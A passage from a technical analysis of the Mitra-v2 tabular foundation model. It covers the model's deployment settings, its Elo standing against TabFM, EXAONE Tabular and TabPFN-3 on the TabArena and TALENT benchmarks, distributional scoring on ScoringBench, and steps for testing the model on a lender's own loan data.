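Before Mitra-v2, *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) had already used a tree of smaller tasks to get past the same ten-class limit. TabICLv2 still uses such a tree, but its network needs the labels at an earlier stage, so it also writes each class as a short code. For example, two digits from 0 to 5 are enough for 35 classes. The network processes the columns once for each digit and averages the results.

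Arranging the classes in a tree can be faster and more accurate than predicting among all of them at once. On a dataset with 2,896 classes, *Modular Multimodal Classification Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports about 82 per cent accuracy for a hierarchical version of TabICL and 65 to 70 per cent for a flat one. Prediction took 4 to 5 minutes with the hierarchical version and 12 to 24 minutes with the flat one. TabICL is a different network, so the size of the advantage may differ for Mitra-v2.

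### What these settings contribute

Tao and colleagues tested the support cap and the column selection on fixed pretrained weights. They used all the benchmark's splits for regression but only one split per dataset for classification, so the classification figures are less reliable.

| Task | Change | Elo before | Elo after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Support cap from 8,192 to 32,768 | 1,848.4 | 1,935.9 | +87.5 |
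| Classification | Column selection turned on | 1,678 | 1,720 | +42 |
| Classification | Support cap then raised from 8,192 to 16,384 | 1,720 | 1,742 | +22 |

The regression gain is surprisingly large. The higher cap can have affected at most five of the 13 datasets, because the others had too few training rows to exceed even the lower cap. The sweep also suggests that the change reduces error on large tables by only about 2 per cent. The leading models are probably so close in accuracy that a small improvement on a few datasets turns many narrow losses into wins.

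Column reduction made less difference in regression because only one of the 13 tables has more than 256 columns. In a test of an earlier configuration, it added about 17 points.

The higher cap alone raised Mitra-v2's regression rating from below EXAONE Tabular's to above it, so part of the model's standing comes from deployment settings rather than pretraining. Amazon developed these settings while testing on TabArena, so they may help less on other data.

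Other models can also gain from changes to their deployment settings. Ning and colleagues raised TabPFN-3's rating by 67 points, without changing its weights, by combining predictions from a pool of 96 configurations. This took about 248 hours of processor time over the 51 datasets. Changing Mitra-v2's settings takes much less computation, but a comparison of default versions still depends partly on how much effort each developer put into the defaults.

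### Settings to change for each kind of table

The user sets these options as environment variables before running the program. For example, `export MITRA_PREDICT_SUPPORT_CAP=8192` lowers the cap in prediction. It is best to change one setting at a time and compare the error on labelled rows not used for fitting.

| Table | What to try | Sign that the current setting is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, more than 16,384 rows | Raise `MITRA_PREDICT_SUPPORT_CAP` to 32,768 if there is time | Error falls with the higher cap |
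| Other tasks, more than 8,192 rows | Lower `MITRA_PREDICT_SUPPORT_CAP` to 8,192 for speed | At the lower cap, error rises by much more than 2 per cent |
| Well over 100,000 rows | Compare Mitra-v2 with boosted trees fitted to all the rows | The trees do better, and their lead grows with the number of rows |
| Classification, more than 256 mostly continuous columns | Raise `MITRA_CLS_MAX_FEATURES` | Error falls with the larger budget, so the selection was discarding useful columns |
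| Classification, more than 256 mostly categorical columns | Remove columns that are clearly irrelevant | The run is very slow or runs out of memory |
| Regression, more than 256 columns | Set `MITRA_FS_METHOD=select` to keep original columns | Error falls with selection, so the combined columns were losing information |
| More than ten classes | Merge rare classes if the application allows it | Accuracy is poor on classes with few rows |

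The software can also change its settings without the user's knowledge if the graphics processor runs out of memory during prediction. It first processes fewer query rows at a time, which doesn't affect accuracy. If that isn't enough, it halves the support cap, repeatedly if necessary, down to a minimum of 8,192. The same table can therefore give slightly different predictions on a processor with less memory, even though the run finishes normally.

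## Judging the claim to lead on TabArena

In Amazon's TabArena ranking of 3 September 2026, Mitra-v2 had the highest Elo rating of any single model, one point above Google's TabFM. That margin is a tie, and TabFM does better on some other measures of the same results. Mitra-v2's lead over older models such as TabPFN-3 is much clearer.

### How TabArena tests a method

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they gathered from 13 earlier benchmarks. They removed duplicates, artificial data, data that was not originally tabular and datasets that didn't come from a real prediction task, mostly by checking datasets one at a time. The remaining 38 classification and 13 regression tasks include predicting credit-card default, hospital readmission and the strength of concrete.

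TabArena uses three-fold cross-validation, so each third of a dataset's rows serves as the test set once. One random division could favour a method by luck, so the benchmark runs the procedure ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times on larger ones, with a new division each time. This gives 30 train/test splits for each of the 17 smaller datasets and nine for each of the 34 larger ones, or 816 in total.

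A method has one hour to fit one configuration on one split, not counting prediction. Methods with adjustable settings can appear in the ranking up to three times: with their default settings, with the best of about 200 configurations, and as a weighted ensemble of those configurations. Tuned methods, including boosted trees, can therefore use about 200 hours on a single split.

The error measure is 1 minus AUC for the 30 two-class datasets, log loss for the eight with more classes, and root mean squared error (RMSE) for regression. RMSE has the same units as the target and gives extra weight to large errors.

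When a method can't run on a dataset, TabArena substitutes the error of a random forest with default settings. Erickson and colleagues chose the random forest because it is weak enough to penalise the method without being unreasonable. A method with many imputed results gets a low rating even if it is accurate where it does run. Mitra-v2 and the other methods near the top have no imputed results.

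### From wins to Elo ratings

TabArena can't simply average the errors, because an RMSE of $20,000 on house prices and an AUC error of 0.05 on loans have no common scale. Its main ranking uses only wins and losses: for each pair of methods, which one had the lower error on the same test rows. From these outcomes it computes a rating $R$ for every method, such that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

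A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance, of beating the other method on a dataset. A lead of 137 points gives a 69 per cent chance, 25 points gives 54 per cent, and 1 point gives 50.1 per cent.

The ratings are the ones that make the observed outcomes most probable. If method A wins 69 of 100 comparisons with method B, the best-fitting difference is 400 × log₁₀(69/31), or 139 points. The September ranking had 85 entries, so one set of ratings had to fit 3,570 pairings. At the best fit, each method's predicted total wins across all opponents equal its actual total. Adding a constant to every rating would not change the predictions, so TabArena sets the default random forest at 1,000.

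TabArena compares every pair of methods on every dataset, so ranking them by Elo gives the same order as ranking them by total wins or average rank. But a method can have a higher Elo than one that beats it on most datasets. Suppose that, on 100 datasets, B beats A on 55, A beats C on 95, and B beats C on 80. A has 140 wins and B has 135, so A gets the higher rating. Without C, B would have the higher rating, so ratings from different pools of methods are not comparable.

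### The ranking of 3 September 2026

Amazon ran Mitra-v2 itself and compared it with the stored results of the other methods on TabArena's public leaderboard. The table shows some of the 43 methods, each in its best configuration. Tao and colleagues got the 95 per cent intervals by recomputing the ratings on 200 random resamples of the results. The values in the last column come from the formula above.

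| Method | Type | Elo | 95% interval | Predicted chance that Mitra-v2 beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM+ | Ensemble | 1,817.4 | +97/−78 | 44% |
| AutoGluon 1.6 (noncommercial preset) | Four-hour portfolio of models | 1,792.9 | +101/−58 | 47% |
| Mitra-v2 | Single model | 1,774.6 | +95/−70 | – |
| TabFM | Single model | 1,773.5 | +99/−95 | 50% |
| EXAONE Tabular | Single model | 1,749.4 | +71/−55 | 54% |
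| TabPFN-3 | Single model | 1,637.5 | +70/−49 | 69% |
| LightGBM | Tuned ensemble | 1,404.0 | +29/−28 | 89% |
| Mitra-v1 | Single model | 1,314.1 | +62/−63 | 93% |

The intervals of Mitra-v2, TabFM and EXAONE Tabular overlap almost completely. Tao and colleagues call the top of the ranking a "statistical tie" and say that readers should interpret their phrase "state-of-the-art level" the same way. In the summary line of the November announcement, Kong claims the lead without mentioning a tie. Both statements fit the ratings, but "shares the lead" would have been more accurate. The announcement also came more than two months after the ranking, and by then Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) had reported a new model 84 points above TabFM.

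The intervals of Mitra-v2 and TabPFN-3 also overlap, by about three points, but here comparing the models directly shows a clear difference. Both were tested on the same datasets, so comparing them dataset by dataset removes much of the noise that widens the intervals. Mitra-v2 had the lower average error on 31 of the 38 classification datasets. If the models were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 10,000 times. Mitra-v2 also had the lower error on 10 of the 13 regression datasets.

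Mitra-v2 often beats TabPFN-3, but its typical margin is small. On the median classification dataset, its error was 2.1 per cent lower. An improvement of that size would raise an AUC of 0.900 to 0.902.

Mitra-v2 and TabFM are nearly tied on both classification and regression. On classification, Mitra-v2 rated 1,756.3, TabFM 1,755.1 and EXAONE Tabular 1,750.8, all well ahead of TabPFN-3 at 1,628.7. On regression, TabFM rated 1,986.8 and Mitra-v2 1,985.6, so Mitra-v2 doesn't lead the single models there. EXAONE Tabular followed at 1,879.5 and TabPFN-3 at 1,798.2. The regression ratings are very uncertain because they are based on only 13 datasets, and Mitra-v2's interval runs from about 1,852 to 2,209.

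### Other measures of the same results

Elo ignores the size of each win. TabArena also reports a measure that keeps it, the gap to best. For each dataset, it is

$$\frac{\text{error} - \text{lowest error}}{\text{error}} \times 100\%$$

where the lowest error is that of the best method in the pool. A method with an error of 0.10 has a gap of 20 per cent if the best method's error is 0.08. The benchmark averages these gaps over the datasets. Qu uses this as the main measure for TabICLv2, because ranks don't show how large the differences are.

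TabFM has a smaller overall gap than Mitra-v2. The table compares the two models on this and other measures, using Tao and colleagues' published results.

| Measure | Mitra-v2 | TabFM | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, all datasets | 1,774.6 | 1,773.5 | Tie |
| Average rank among 85 entries | 9.02 | 9.06 | Tie |
| Gap to best, all datasets | 7.1% | 5.3% | TabFM |
| Gap to best, classification | 9.0% | 6.3% | TabFM |
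| Gap to best, regression | 1.5% | 2.4% | Mitra-v2 |
| Lower error of the two, classification | 13 of 38 | 25 of 38 | TabFM |
| Lower error of the two, regression | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 | Tie |
| First places, classification | 5.5 | 7.8 | TabFM |
| First places, regression | 3.6 | 1.5 | Mitra-v2 |

TabFM had a lower error than Mitra-v2 on 32 of the 51 datasets, yet they have the same rating because, as in the example with three methods, the rating also depends on how each did against the other models. Their average ranks are almost equal, so TabFM probably ranked further below Mitra-v2 on the datasets where it lost than above it on the datasets where it won. TabFM's 25 to 13 lead on the classification datasets may still be luck. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

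The gap to best also has a weakness, because a few datasets with nearly perfect scores can dominate the average. An AUC of 0.998 against a best of 0.999 counts as a gap of 50 per cent, since the error is twice as large, while 0.80 against 0.81 on a harder dataset counts as only 5 per cent. Such nearly perfect scores may explain part of TabFM's lead.

Tao and colleagues emphasise how often Mitra-v2 came first. It was the best of all the entries on 9.1 of the 51 datasets, compared with 3.6 for EXAONE Tabular and 5.7 for the four AutoGluon portfolios combined. (The counts include fractions, probably because different methods win different splits of the same dataset.) They conclude that a portfolio is the safer default, but that Mitra-v2 is more often the single best method. They give no overall count for TabFM in that discussion, but its counts for the two kinds of task add up to 9.3, slightly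 more than Mitra-v2's total.

Such disagreements between measures are common. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards, including TabArena's results from December 2025. For each pair of top models, it checked whether the difference in average score was large compared with its variation between datasets, whether the model with the better average won on more than 60 per cent of the datasets, and whether that model would stay ahead if up to a fifth of the datasets were removed. Between 58 and 61 per cent of the TabArena comparisons failed at least one check.

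This figure probably exaggerates the problem for TabArena's own ranking. Oh averaged the raw errors, so a regression dataset with a target in the thousands can outweigh all the others. Elo avoids this by counting only wins. But the 60 per cent check doesn't depend on the averages and is easy to apply to the September results. Mitra-v2 had a lower error than TabPFN-3 on 80 per cent of the datasets, than EXAONE Tabular on 63 per cent and than TabFM on 37 per cent. By this standard, it is clearly better than TabPFN-3, narrowly better than EXAONE Tabular and not better than TabFM.

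### What counts as a single model

Mitra-v2's entry averages the predictions of eight fine-tuned copies of the network. Amazon counts it as a single model because the copies all start from the same pretrained weights and use the same configuration. This is reasonable by TabArena's standards, since the benchmark also fits conventional methods as eight bagged copies and counts a boosted-tree entry made this way as one method. TabPFN-3 also averages eight predictions by default, as Ning and colleagues note, each made from a differently preprocessed version of the data.

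AutoGluon's portfolios combine many different models and have a four-hour time limit, so they are outside this class. TabFM+ is harder to place. Tao and colleagues describe it as an ensemble built from several views of the data. They leave it out of their main tables because TabArena lists it among the four-hour systems, yet they include AutoGluon's four-hour portfolios in the same tables. Without TabFM+, Mitra-v2 is second in the main overall table, but it is third in the complete table in the appendix.

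The omission matters to a reader who wants to know which system is the most accurate, because TabFM+ had both the highest rating and the smallest gap to best, 5.0 per cent. It doesn't affect a claim about single models, and it doesn't change any ratings, since Amazon computed them all with TabFM+ in the pool.

"Single model" also doesn't mean that the models did the same amount of work. Mitra-v2's entry has the label "default", but its default includes fine-tuning, while TabFM, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 ran without it. In October 2026, Ning and colleagues measured what fine-tuning would add to some of these rivals on TabArena:

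| Model | Gain from fine-tuning all the weights | Gain from training a small correction to attention |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | +28 | +20 |
| TabPFN-3 | +25 | +26 |
| TabICLv2 | +77 | +82 |

The small correction changes how strongly rows and columns attend to one another, and it trains at most 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the full model contains. The gains were measured in a different pool, so adding them to the September ratings gives only a rough estimate. A fine-tuned TabFM would probably rate a little above Mitra-v2, but well within the margin of error. A fine-tuned TabPFN-3 would still be more than 100 points behind, so fine-tuning explains only a small part of Mitra-v2's lead over TabPFN-3.

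### The improvement over Mitra-v1

Mitra-v2 rates 460 points above Mitra-v1 in the same pool, but this difference reflects both better predictions and the ability to run on more datasets. Mitra-v2 ran on all 51 datasets, while Mitra-v1 couldn't run on 18 of them (12 for classification and 6 for regression). The random forest's results replaced the missing ones and lowered Mitra-v1's rating.

Among the 33 datasets that both versions could handle, Mitra-v2 had the lower error on all 26 classification datasets and six of the seven regression datasets. This comparison uses no imputed results, so it is good evidence that the new version is more accurate as well as more widely applicable.

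### Did Amazon tune the model to the benchmark?

Amazon developed Mitra-v2's settings while testing on TabArena, which Tao and colleagues call "the protocol it was developed against". Some of these settings have a large effect. For example, the higher support cap lifted Mitra-v2 past EXAONE Tabular on regression.

Tao and colleagues reply that they apply the same rules to every dataset, using only its training data. They found that choosing the support cap separately for each dataset would have scored higher, but they rejected this because it requires knowing the test results. According to AutoGluon, the team also confirmed the recipe on a later checkpoint and on a held-out fold.

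Uniform rules prevent the worst kind of tuning, but they can still suit one collection of datasets better than others. The thresholds in Amazon's rules, such as 16,384 rows and 256 columns, came from experiments on a small number of tables. In regression, the rule for wide tables applies to only one dataset, a chemistry table called QSAR with 1,024 features, so choosing that rule is close to choosing a setting for QSAR. The held-out fold probably contains other rows from the same tables, and if so, it offers limited protection against this kind of tuning.

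TabArena's datasets and results are public, so developers of rival models can tune to it too. The order of the top three could easily depend on which developers tuned more. Mitra-v2's lead over TabPFN-3 is larger and appears on most of the datasets, so tuning is less likely to explain it.

### Did the time limit favour anyone?

Tao and colleagues stress that Mitra-v2 stayed within the one-hour limit, while some of TabFM's fits took up to 98 minutes. TabFM's rating might have been lower if it had stopped after an hour. They don't report on how many datasets TabFM exceeded the limit.

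The effect is probably small, since TabFM usually takes two to three minutes per split and Mitra-v2 takes about nine. The excess time doesn't show that TabFM generally needed more computation. Mitra-v2's own runs took more than an hour, including prediction, on two wide datasets, which the rules allow.

Differences in hardware also make the comparison harder. TabArena lets each developer choose the processor, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results less comparable when a method reaches the time limit. They ran the foundation models in their first ranking on an L40S, while Amazon timed Mitra-v2's classification runs on an H100. A slower processor would leave Mitra-v2 with fewer fine-tuned copies on the largest datasets. Most datasets take far less than an hour, so the choice of processor shouldn't matter for them.

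### Who runs the benchmark?

Several of TabArena's authors also build models that compete on it. Nick Erickson and colleagues disclose that three of the seven authors develop AutoGluon, two are authors of TabPFNv2 and one is an author of TabICL. Two worked at Amazon Web Services, and Frank Hutter is affiliated with Prior Labs. Erickson has since co-authored both the Mitra-v1 paper and the TabPFN-3 report, and three other TabArena authors worked on TabPFN-3.

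People with a stake in the outcome therefore helped choose the datasets, metrics and rules. But their interests conflict, which makes it harder to favour one company. Google's TabFM and LG's EXAONE Tabular both rate above TabPFN-3, although none of the seven listed a connection to Google or LG. The team also publishes its code, predictions and reasons for accepting or rejecting each dataset.

Mitra-v2's results come from Amazon's own runs, but outsiders can recompute the ratings from the published errors and rerun the model to check those errors.

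### Are the datasets representative?

TabArena covers only tables with between 500 and 250,000 training rows for which a random split makes sense. The TabArena paper states these limits and leaves other kinds of data for later versions. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) criticises both TabArena and TALENT for leaning towards small and medium tables of this kind, on which tabular foundation models already win.

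A random split makes sense when the rows to predict resemble the labelled rows. *Beyond IID* (2026), which shares several authors with TabArena, gives the example of two people using the same payment records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, and a random split imitates that task well. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so their model will be applied only to transactions later than the ones it learned from. A random split would overstate that model's performance, so it needs a temporal split, which tests on later rows. Similarly, a model meant for new hospitals needs a grouped split, which puts all of a hospital's rows in either the training set or the test set.

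To cover such tasks, the team built a second benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets. They tested 11 models on it, including three tabular foundation models but not Mitra-v2. The foundation models did best on small tables with random splits and stayed competitive on temporal tasks with up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks performed better on grouped data and on the largest tables.

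*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) finds random splits adequate for typical benchmark datasets without temporal structure. If rows are ordered in time or belong to groups, a random split puts related rows in both the training and test sets and makes the scores too high. Erickson and colleagues tried to exclude such datasets from TabArena, so the random splits are a reason to limit the claim to tasks without such structure, but not to reject the ranking. A lender who uses past loans to predict next year's defaults has a temporal task, and TabArena doesn't measure how well Mitra-v2 would do on it.

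## Checking the result on other benchmarks

On TALENT, a collection of 300 real datasets, Mitra-v2 again rates close to TabFM and EXAONE Tabular, with TabFM slightly ahead. Mitra-v2's lead over TabPFN-3 is about half as large as on TabArena. A third benchmark, ScoringBench, tests whether regression models predict the right range of outcomes. Mitra-v2 reportedly ranks first there, but this has not yet been confirmed.

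### Why a second benchmark matters

Amazon chose Mitra-v2's settings partly by how well they scored on TabArena, so part of any resulting gain is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings, and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. The top three single models on TabArena are only 25 points apart, so an error of this size could change their order.

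Testing on a second benchmark helps show whether a good result on the first was luck, as long as the team didn't use the second benchmark to choose the settings. Tao and colleagues ran the released models on TALENT with the configuration they had used on TabArena.

### How TALENT tests a method

| | TabArena | TALENT |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 51 | 300, with 274 in the main ranking |
| Division of the rows | Three-fold cross-validation | One fixed split: 64% training, 16% validation, 20% test |
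| Repetition | 9 or 30 different splits | 15 random seeds on the same split |
| Time limit | One hour per fit | None |
| Settings | Default and tuned versions | Each method's recommended defaults |
| Classification score | AUC or log loss | Accuracy |
| Regression score | RMSE | RMSE |

A seed fixes the random choices a method makes, such as which support rows it samples. Averaging over 15 seeds removes most of this randomness, but every run uses the same test rows, so a test set that happens to suit one method will favour it in all 15. TALENT compensates by using more datasets, which makes its Elo ratings more precise than TabArena's. TALENT also has no time limit, so it doesn't matter here that some of TabFM's fits on TabArena took more than an hour.

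The developers of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 used 26 of the 300 datasets (15 for classification and 11 for regression) while building their models. Tao and colleagues leave these out of the main ranking, as did the reports on TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. Leaving them out makes little difference to the top of the ranking. With all 300 datasets included and validation rows available to the leading models, the ratings are 1,516.6 for TabFM, 1,510.4 for EXAONE Tabular and 1,488.6 for Mitra-v2.

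The main ranking excludes only the data used to develop the rivals. If TALENT shares any datasets with TabArena, which Amazon used to develop Mitra-v2, those datasets remain in the ranking and make it a less independent check.

### Should the model see the validation rows?

TALENT's fixed split may be unfair, because models differ in how they use the validation rows. The example below uses a table of 10,000 rows.

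1. TALENT assigns 6,400 rows to training, 1,600 to validation and 2,000 to testing.
2. A boosted-tree program learns from the 6,400 training rows. It uses the 1,600 validation rows to choose its settings or decide when to stop adding trees.
3. TabFM and EXAONE Tabular have nothing to tune, so their developers recommend adding the validation rows to the support rows. These models then predict from 8,000 labelled rows.
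4. Mitra-v2 normally uses the validation rows to decide when to stop fine-tuning, and predicts from the 6,400 training rows.

None of these uses reveals the test labels. But if every model were run in its usual way, TabFM and EXAONE Tabular would have 25 per cent more support rows than Mitra-v2. Tao and colleagues therefore ranked the models twice, once with only training rows as support for every in-context model and once with the validation rows added for the three leading models. Mitra-v2's fine-tuning is the same in both rankings.

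| Method | Elo, training rows only | 95% interval | Elo, validation rows added | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1,503.2 | +62/−56 | 1,527.7 | +67/−58 |
| Mitra-v2 | 1,479.7 | +60/−54 | 1,490.2 | +66/−60 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 1,451.8 | +52/−46 | 1,519.0 | +57/−52 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,414.8 | +54/−50 | 1,404.8 | +52/−48 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,399.6 | +54/−49 | 1,393.9 | +53/−49 |
| CatBoost | 1,153.2 | +30/−29 | 1,154.7 | +30/−29 |

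Adding the validation rows moves EXAONE Tabular from third place to second, ahead of Mitra-v2. On the 173 datasets with at most ten classes, average accuracy rises by 0.20 percentage points for TabFM, 0.29 for Mitra-v2 and 0.36 for EXAONE Tabular. On the 89 regression datasets, the typical error falls by about 2 per cent for TabFM and Mitra-v2 and 3 per cent for EXAONE Tabular. Mitra-v2's rating rises by only 11 points because its closest rivals improve too.

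The ranking with validation rows is closer to normal use, since someone making predictions would usually give the model every labelled row. It is also slightly fairer to TabFM and EXAONE Tabular, because when only training rows serve as support, Mitra-v2 still uses the validation rows to decide when to stop fine-tuning, while the other two get no benefit from them.

The intervals of the top three overlap heavily in both rankings, so TALENT, like TabArena, indicates a tie. The ratings imply that Mitra-v2 would beat TabFM on 47 per cent of datasets with only the training rows and on 45 per cent with the validation rows added.

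The ranking with training rows only is better for comparing Mitra-v2 with TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, because those two models use only training rows as support in both rankings. Tao and colleagues tried adding the validation rows for TabPFN-3, which made it slightly worse. Mitra-v2 leads TabPFN-3 by 65 points in the ranking with training rows only, which means it should win on about 59 per cent of datasets. On TabArena, it led by 137 points, which corresponds to winning on about 69 per cent.

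Tao and colleagues call this separation "wide", but the two models' intervals overlap by more than 40 points. Counting wins dataset by dataset would be more sensitive, as it was on TabArena, but they don't report that count for TALENT. Mitra-v2 is probably the better model on these datasets too, though by a smaller margin than on TabArena.

The lead over conventional methods is much clearer. Mitra-v2 rates more than 300 points above CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree programs on TALENT. These programs ran with default settings, so tuning them would probably narrow the gap.

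### Results for each kind of task

TALENT has three groups of datasets, each with its own ratings. The first number in each table cell is the rating with training rows only, and the second is the rating when the three leading models also use the validation rows.

| Method | At most ten classes (173 datasets) | More than ten classes (12 datasets) | Regression (89 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1,519 / 1,529 | Cannot run | 1,480 / 1,530 |
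| Mitra-v2 | 1,444 / 1,449 | 2,070 / 2,204 | 1,499 / 1,516 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 1,433 / 1,501 | 1,770 / 1,835 | 1,467 / 1,533 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,404 / 1,396 | 1,850 / 1,842 | 1,395 / 1,382 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,402 / 1,396 | 1,800 / 1,809 | 1,357 / 1,353 |

Mitra-v2 does best on the 12 datasets with more than ten classes. It ranks first among all methods, 220 points ahead of TabPFN-3 with training rows only, even though its pretraining tables never had more than ten classes. With only 12 datasets, the size of the lead is very uncertain, but Mitra-v2 comes first in both rankings.

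TabFM accepts at most ten classes, so it has no results on these 12 datasets. Tao and colleagues still include them in its overall rating, using scores estimated from its five nearest neighbours in the results. These estimates are probably better than the scores of a default random forest, which TabArena's rule would have given TabFM. TabFM's small overall lead on TALENT therefore depends partly on estimated scores for datasets it can't process.

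Mitra-v2 has the highest regression rating on TALENT with training rows only and the third highest with validation rows added, but the top three models are within 33 points of one another in both cases. TALENT is a better test of regression than TabArena because it has 89 regression datasets, compared with TabArena's 13. The TALENT results don't reproduce Mitra-v2's 106-point regression lead over EXAONE Tabular on TabArena.

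Mitra-v2's weakest results are on ordinary classification, where it trails TabFM by 75 points with training rows only and by 81 with validation rows. The intervals are about 70 to 80 points either way, so chance could explain some of the gap. But TabFM also had lower error on 25 of TabArena's 38 classification datasets, and together the results suggest it is somewhat better at this kind of task. The difference is small in practice, with Mitra-v2 making about 12 more mistakes per 10,000 predictions with training rows only and 19 more with the validation rows.

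The change of metric may contribute to the gap. If Mitra-v2's class-balanced support samples made it predict the rarer class too often, that would lower its accuracy but not its AUC. This could explain only part of the gap, since the software balances the classes only on large two-class tables.

Amazon ran the TALENT comparison itself, including the new runs of TabFM and EXAONE Tabular with training rows only. The public release includes the errors for TabArena but not for TALENT, so outsiders would have to rerun the model to check these ratings. A competitor came first in the comparison, so there is little reason to suspect Amazon arranged it to favour Mitra-v2.

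### Scoring a whole distribution

For regression, TabArena and TALENT score only point predictions, so neither tests the quality of the probabilities that Mitra-v2 assigns to its 1,000 bins.

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty based on what actually happened. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower average penalty than the true distribution, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hiding its uncertainty. One widely used proper rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Landsgesell and Knoll (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, give a version for predictions in bins:

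$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) \approx \sum_{i} \big(F(x_i) - \mathbb{1}\{x_i \ge y\}\big)^2\, \Delta x_i$$

Here $F(x_i)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is no higher than bin $i$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The term $\mathbb{1}\{x_i \ge y\}$ is 1 for the bin that contains the outcome and all higher bins, and 0 for lower bins. The width of bin $i$ is $\Delta x_i$. Lower scores are better.

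The two loan forecasts from the section on the network's output heads show how this works. Forecast A gave probabilities of 0.50, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 to five bins, each $2,000 wide, and forecast B gave 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0. Both have a mean of $4,000. Suppose two models make these forecasts for the same loan, and the lender loses $1,000, which is in the lowest bin. The cumulative probabilities for forecast A are 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 and 1, and each should have been 1. Its score is

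$$(0.50^2 + 0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 + 0^2) \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}190$$

The table compares this with forecast B and with a model that predicts exactly $4,000 with no uncertainty. For such a model, CRPS is the size of the error.

| Forecast | CRPS if the loss is $1,000 | CRPS if the loss is $5,000 | Average CRPS if losses follow distribution A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,190 | 1,590 | 1,810 |
| B | 2,140 | 540 | 2,400 |
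| Exactly $4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 |

RMSE can't distinguish between these three forecasts because they have the same point prediction, whereas CRPS can. Forecast B scores better on a single loan that happens to lose $5,000, but forecast A has the best average score if losses follow distribution A.

Better point predictions don't guarantee better predicted distributions. On a dataset of house prices in Ames, Iowa, Landsgesell and Knoll found that TabICLv2 explained 32 percentage points more of the variance than RealTabPFN-2.5, but its 95 per cent intervals scored about 14 per cent worse. They suggest that TabICLv2's intervals were too narrow.

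### What ScoringBench reports

Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) turned this idea into *ScoringBench*, a public benchmark of 101 regression datasets. They use five-fold cross-validation, with at most 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows per fold. They acknowledge that such small tables may slightly favour in-context models, since boosted trees can't benefit from the rest of a larger dataset.

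The benchmark ranks models separately on 44 metrics, including RMSE, CRPS and versions of CRPS that weight very low or very high outcomes more heavily. Another is the interval score, which adds the width of a predicted interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. For a 90 per cent interval, missing the outcome by one dollar adds as much to the score as widening the interval by 20 dollars. A lender worried about rare, large losses might choose a different model from a lender who wants the best forecast of a typical loss.

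In the CRPS ranking of 8 September 2026, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 were nearly tied for first, with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. TabPFN-3 had been clearly behind EXAONE Tabular on regression in both TabArena and TALENT. The different datasets may explain some of the change, but the RMSE rankings may also not hold for predicted distributions.

That ranking doesn't include Mitra-v2, which joined the live leaderboard later. According to a machine-written French summary of Kong's November announcement, the fine-tuned model ranks first on ScoringBench, but the summary gives no metric, score or date. ScoringBench has 44 rankings, so it isn't clear what "first" means, and the leaderboard can change whenever someone submits a new model. The paper by Landsgesell and colleagues doesn't confirm the result.

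A first place is plausible, because fine-tuning has helped other models on this benchmark. In an earlier ranking, fine-tuning improved TabICLv2's average CRPS rank from 12.00 to 9.44. The developers had fine-tuned TabICLv2 to minimise CRPS, and it did not improve on the log score, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Amazon pretrained Mitra-v2's regressor with cross-entropy, which corresponds to the log score, so Mitra-v2's rank could also depend on the metric.

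## Testing the model on your own data

A lender can find out whether Mitra-v2 beats its current model by running a trial on its own loan records. A high rating on TabArena doesn't guarantee a better result on those loans. Outside researchers found the first version of Mitra the best method on some tasks and the worst on others.

| Step | Usual mistake | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the rows by time or group | Splitting at random when the model will face later loans or new branches | Scores drop sharply on the newest loans |
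| 2. Set aside a test set | Using it to choose settings | The winner's lead shrinks on the next batch of data |
| 3. Choose the score | Using AUC when the decision depends on the size of the probability | The model that ranks applicants best loses money at the lender's cutoff |
| 4. Tune a boosted-tree rival | Leaving the trees on default settings or trying only a few others | The trees were still improving when the search stopped |
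| 5. Check calibration | Trusting the probabilities because the AUC is high | The average predicted default rate differs from the actual rate |
| 6. Repeat the comparison | Relying on one split | The winner changes when the split changes |
| 7. Measure time and cost | Timing only the `fit` command | Mitra-v2 seems to fit in under a second |

### Splitting the loans

A test of how well the model predicts defaults on future loans needs a temporal split, where the test loans are newer than the training loans. The split also has to account for when the lender learned each outcome. If "default" means missing payments within 12 months, then on 1 January 2025 the lender knew the full outcomes only of loans issued before January 2024. Training on later loans would give the model information that nobody had at the time.

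| Loans issued | Use |
|---|---|
| January 2019 to June 2022 | Training |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | Left out at first, because their outcomes were incomplete in July 2023 |
| July to December 2023 | Validation, for choosing settings |
| January to December 2024 | Left out, because their outcomes were incomplete in January 2025 |
| January to June 2025 | Test |

After choosing the settings, the lender can add the loans from July 2022 to June 2023 to the training rows, refit each model and score the test loans once.

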